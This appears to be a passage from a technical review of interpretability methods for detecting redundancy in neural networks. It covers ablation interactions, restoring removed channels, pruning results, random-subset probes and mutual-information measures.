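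Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, accept the second possibility as a general weakness of the method, because a vital property can then look unimportant. They cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues where this may have happened, since single ablations gave no sign that selectivity was useful but cumulative ablations did.

Their other objection applies even when nothing is redundant. An ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit in place, so it can show what the trained network relies on, but not whether the network needed to learn it. To test that, they added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity.

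Penalising selectivity during training improved accuracy by more than 2 percent in an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, while cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. The penalty also reduced selectivity in combinations of units, which suggests that it had not simply moved selectivity off the individual units' axes.

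This kind of retraining shows that a task does not require a certain property. But it does not show whether the original model had redundancy, because the retrained network may have found another solution.

### Testing pairs, and a dispute over the sign

The smallest joint test removes two parts together and compares the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Researchers disagree about which result indicates redundancy.

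*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats joint damage far above the sum of the damage from separate ablations as the signature of redundancy. It found this pattern after ablating a large group of attention heads that help GPT-2 and similar models continue a repeated sequence. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses "redundancy" for the opposite result. It reports that in a model trained on gene activity in single cells, ablating related features in pairs had joint effects below the sum of their separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74.

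Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also interpreted a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects as redundancy. They studied a small transformer that decides whether a jet, a spray of particles from a high-energy collision, came from a top quark. Zeroing two heads in the first layer together lowered the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers by 0.73, while the drops from zeroing each head alone added up to 2.24. They concluded that each head partly compensates for the other.

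But compensation should make the joint damage larger than the sum of the separate damages. If A and B are copies and either is enough, removing one does no damage, while removing both eliminates everything they contribute. Now suppose B can work only with what A provides. Removing either one does 1 unit of damage and removing both also does 1 unit, so the joint damage is half the sum, even though neither part can replace the other.

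The confusion may come from a different experiment, in which a researcher starts with both copies removed and adds them back. Either copy alone restores the full signal, so the joint benefit of the two is less than the sum of their separate benefits. The sign of the difference that indicates redundancy therefore depends on whether the experiment adds parts or removes them.

We can calculate from the sums in the jet study's table that removing the more important of the two heads alone causes damage of about 1.51, and removing the other alone causes 0.73. Removing both also caused 0.73, about half the damage from removing the more important head alone. In all four pairs of heads that share a layer, the joint damage equals the damage from removing one head alone to within 0.001. A likely explanation is that the second mask in a layer overwrote the first, so that only one head was off. If so,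 these four results are not evidence for or against redundancy.

The pairs from different layers don't show this pattern. For the two most important heads, one in the first layer and one in the second, the joint drop was 2.57 and the sum was 3.01. Rai and Ganguly traced a strong flow of information from the earlier head to the later one, so a chain explains this result well.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested the difference on GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model must supply the right person's name. They replaced the outputs of attention heads with the outputs the same heads produced on prompts with other names. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, and others use this information to suppress the repeated name. For all 36 pairs with one head from each group, replacing both outputs together had a smaller effect than the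 sum of the effects of replacing each alone, as we would expect from a chain.

Some known backup heads showed the opposite pattern. One head's effect on the logit difference rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main name-moving heads were removed. But the effects of three of the four backups that most resembled those main heads hardly changed, with interactions of at most 0.02. Similar behaviour in the intact model is therefore weak evidence that one part can replace another.

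A joint drop larger than the sum of the separate drops isn't conclusive evidence of redundancy either. The counterweight described earlier is a neuron that cancels 0.7 of the 1.0 that a head adds to a logit. Removing the neuron alone raises the logit by 0.7, while removing the head, or both, lowers it by 0.3. The separate drops add up to −0.4, so the joint drop of 0.3 exceeds their sum even though there is no spare copy. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a joint drop above the sum in all eight pairs that combined a head that suppresses the repeated name with a head that pushes towards the wrong answer. The sign of each separate effect helps distinguish the two cases, because removing a counterweight alone improves the answer and removing a spare copy doesn't.

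There may be no simple rule for predicting the sign from the type of component. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) looked for such a rule in three pairs, each consisting of an attention head and a feed-forward block, and found none.

Combining several tests, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does, gives more convincing evidence of redundancy. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name-moving heads changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them together with eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. A signal merely spread across the heads would give a ratio of 1, because the logit difference is linear in the logits. It could give 1.9 if the damage were measured in KL divergence.

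Counterweights could still raise the ratio, so another test is needed. The paper removed the main heads and held the heads it had identified as backups at their outputs from the intact run, which prevented them from reacting. The logit difference then fell sharply, so their reaction had been sustaining the answer. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the same backups, so a disturbance of that size isn't enough by itself to make those heads look important.

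### Removing channels and restoring one

Another way to look for copies is to remove several parts and then restore one. In the ten-channel example, restoring one channel after removing all ten undoes 10 percent of the KL for independent signals, 19 percent for a spread signal and 100 percent for copies. With two channels, the figures are 50, 75 and 100 percent, so the cases are harder to tell apart.

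Peng and colleagues ran the two-part version on their model with four parallel residual streams. They borrowed the design from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then restore it to check that it caused the loss. At one layer, they set two streams to zero and measured the average KL. They then restored one of the two from the intact run, left the other at zero and measured the KL again. The recovery is the share of the damage that disappeared:

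$$\text{Recovery}=1-\frac{K_{\text{one stream at zero}}}{K_{\text{both streams at zero}}}$$

The table gives their recoveries, averaged over layers. The share of the KL that remains after restoring one stream is the effect of ablating the other stream alone. The last column, calculated from the recoveries, is the sum of the square roots of the two remaining shares. By the limit derived above, this sum would be 1 for two parts of one spread signal. It would be 1.41 for two equal independent signals and 0 for two full copies.

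| Pair of streams | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 1.04 |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 0.94 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% | 1.12 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% | 1.08 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% | 1.06 |

Peng and colleagues call streams 0 and 2 functionally redundant because restoring either one can undo much of the damage. They call streams 1 and 3 asymmetric because restoring stream 3 helps about 16 points more than restoring stream 1. Streams 1 and 3 have similar contents by a standard statistical measure, so similar contents evidently don't make two streams interchangeable.

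The evidence for redundancy is weaker. Either stream gives a recovery of about 75 percent, as it would if each carried half of a spread signal, and all six pairs come close to the prediction for such a signal. A spread signal would make sense in this design, because each layer reads a weighted sum of the four streams, and zeroing one removes part of the sum. Streams 0 and 2 are the only pair clearly below 1, which may indicate a little redundancy. But the figures are averages over layers, and some of the changes are probably too large for the quadratic approximation.

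Restoring either stream always undid more than half of the damage, which rules out the idea that the signal disappears unless both are present. Removing all four streams and restoring one would be a stronger test. That would undo 44 percent of the damage if the signal were spread equally across the four streams, and still 100 percent if each stream held a full copy.

### Removing a tenth of the stream in every block

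Experiments on compressing models show the effect of removing hundreds of dimensions at once. SliceGPT, developed by Ashkboos and colleagues, rotates a model and deletes the directions along which the stream's values are smallest. Thrash and colleagues compared it with their own method, which also takes the output's sensitivity into account, by measuring the average KL divergence on Wikipedia text.

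| Model | SliceGPT, 10% removed | SliceGPT, 30% removed | Sensitivity-based choice, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.28 | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.52 | 1.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.40 |

SliceGPT removes directions in every block, so these figures aren't comparable with single-layer ablations. Later layers can't write the deleted values back, and errors from many layers combine.

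Still, they show how negligible effects can add up. A tenth of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions is about 410. If the damage of 0.75 nats were divided equally among those directions and the model's 32 blocks, removing one direction in one block would do about 0.00006 nats of damage. Anyone who tested the directions one at a time might have called the model robust to losing them. But the model evidently depends on some of the information they carry, or at least can't replace it without further training.

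The choice of directions also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, taking sensitivity into account when choosing them nearly halved the KL divergence, although both methods removed the same number of dimensions. Small values along a direction therefore don't show that it is unused.

Removing 30 percent of the dimensions instead of 10 percent multiplied the KL by between 2.7 and 5. Independent signals of equal importance would triple it, and a spread signal would raise it ninefold. But this doesn't show that the channels hold independent signals, because SliceGPT chooses axes whose values are uncorrelated. One spread signal would therefore tend to lie along a single axis. SliceGPT also removes the smallest directions first, so later removals raise the KL more. The figures do show that these models don't have a tenth of their dimensions to spare in every block, at least among the directions that either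 method selected.

Accuracy alone would have made the change look small. With SliceGPT at 10 percent, Phi-3's average score on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 72.95 to 72.84 percent, while its perplexity rose from 4.30 to 6.38. By Felicio's relation, its KL divergence of 0.52 nats would correspond to a changed top choice at roughly 9 to 41 percent of tokens.

Pruning reduced scores more on tasks in which the model had to write its own answers. At the same level of pruning, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 71.4 to 58.8 percent on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, and from 76.6 to 66.0 percent on school mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.8 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks and 11.1 on IFEval. Because the contrast appears within a single model, differences between models don't explain the contrast with Phi-3. Thrash and colleagues used different texts to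 choose the directions for the two kinds of task, which could explain part of the gap.

### Keeping a random subset

A researcher can also keep only a few channels, rather than remove a few, and test how much information they contain. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) did this with image models by training separate new linear probes on random subsets of the neurons in the layer just before the output. They measured redundancy as the largest share of neurons they could discard while keeping, on average across subsets, a chosen fraction of the full layer's accuracy.

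ResNet50 is a 50-layer network whose last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons. A random fifth of these neurons came within 5 percent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The layer's apparent redundancy depended strongly on the task. A random tenth was enough to reach 90 percent of the full accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on breeds of cats and dogs, but classifying 102 kinds of flower required four fifths. Different random subsets of the same size performed almost equally well, which rules out the possibility that a few special neurons held the information.

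Nanda and colleagues also found that a large enough random subset of $k$ neurons did about as well as the $k$ directions along which the layer varied most. This suggests the useful information occupies relatively few directions, each spread over many neurons. When they retrained the network with a narrower layer, the redundancy fell.

Like the probes in the first section, this test shows what the neurons contain, not what the network can use. In the ten-channel example, a probe trained on one channel could recover the whole signal from a full copy, or from a tenth of the spread signal by multiplying its value by ten. The test can rule out independent signals, but it would label both of these cases redundant, even though the model's later layers would lose 90 percent of the spread signal if only one channel remained.

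To test what the model can use, the experimenter would keep a random subset of channels, leave later layers unchanged and measure the KL. Keeping half of the channels of a spread signal produces a quarter of the total KL, while keeping half of a set of full copies produces none. The experimenter could then double the surviving values and measure again. Doubling would restore the spread signal, but not independent signals whose channels were removed.

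### Measuring shared information

Information theory offers a measure of redundancy that requires no probe. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. For two channels $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a property $Y$ of the text, researchers can calculate

$$I(X_1;Y)+I(X_2;Y)-I(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

Suppose $Y$ is the result of a fair coin toss and both channels record it. Each channel supplies 1 bit about $Y$, and the two together also supply 1 bit, so the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. If $Y$ consists of two separate tosses and each channel records a different one, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If $Y$ is whether the two tosses agree, neither channel is informative alone but together they determine $Y$, so the result is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Overlapping and complementary information have opposite signs and can cancel, so a result of zero doesn't prove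 that there is no overlap.

A positive value rules out channels that carry entirely separate information about the property. But it can't distinguish a signal spread across channels from copies of the same signal, because a channel that holds half of a noiseless signal still determines the whole. It also doesn't show that the model uses either channel. When Morcos and colleagues repeated their selectivity tests with mutual information, it too was a poor predictor of a unit's importance.

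A spare copy can also mislead an experiment that uses a probe. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, consider a network in which two identical neurons record whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle. A probe might learn to read one neuron while the network's later layers use the other. Changing the neuron that the probe reads would then not change the output, and the experimenter might conclude that the network doesn't use this information.

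One proposal is to train the probe with dropout, so that it has to read every neuron with relevant information. In a small classifier with an accuracy of about 51 percent, using an ordinary probe to correct the internal record of whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle raised accuracy to 53 percent. A dropout probe raised it to 54 percent. If the information is redundant, dropout should help, but the gain here was small. In a simulation of cars at a road junction, varying the dropout rate from 0 to 0.8 made no significant difference.
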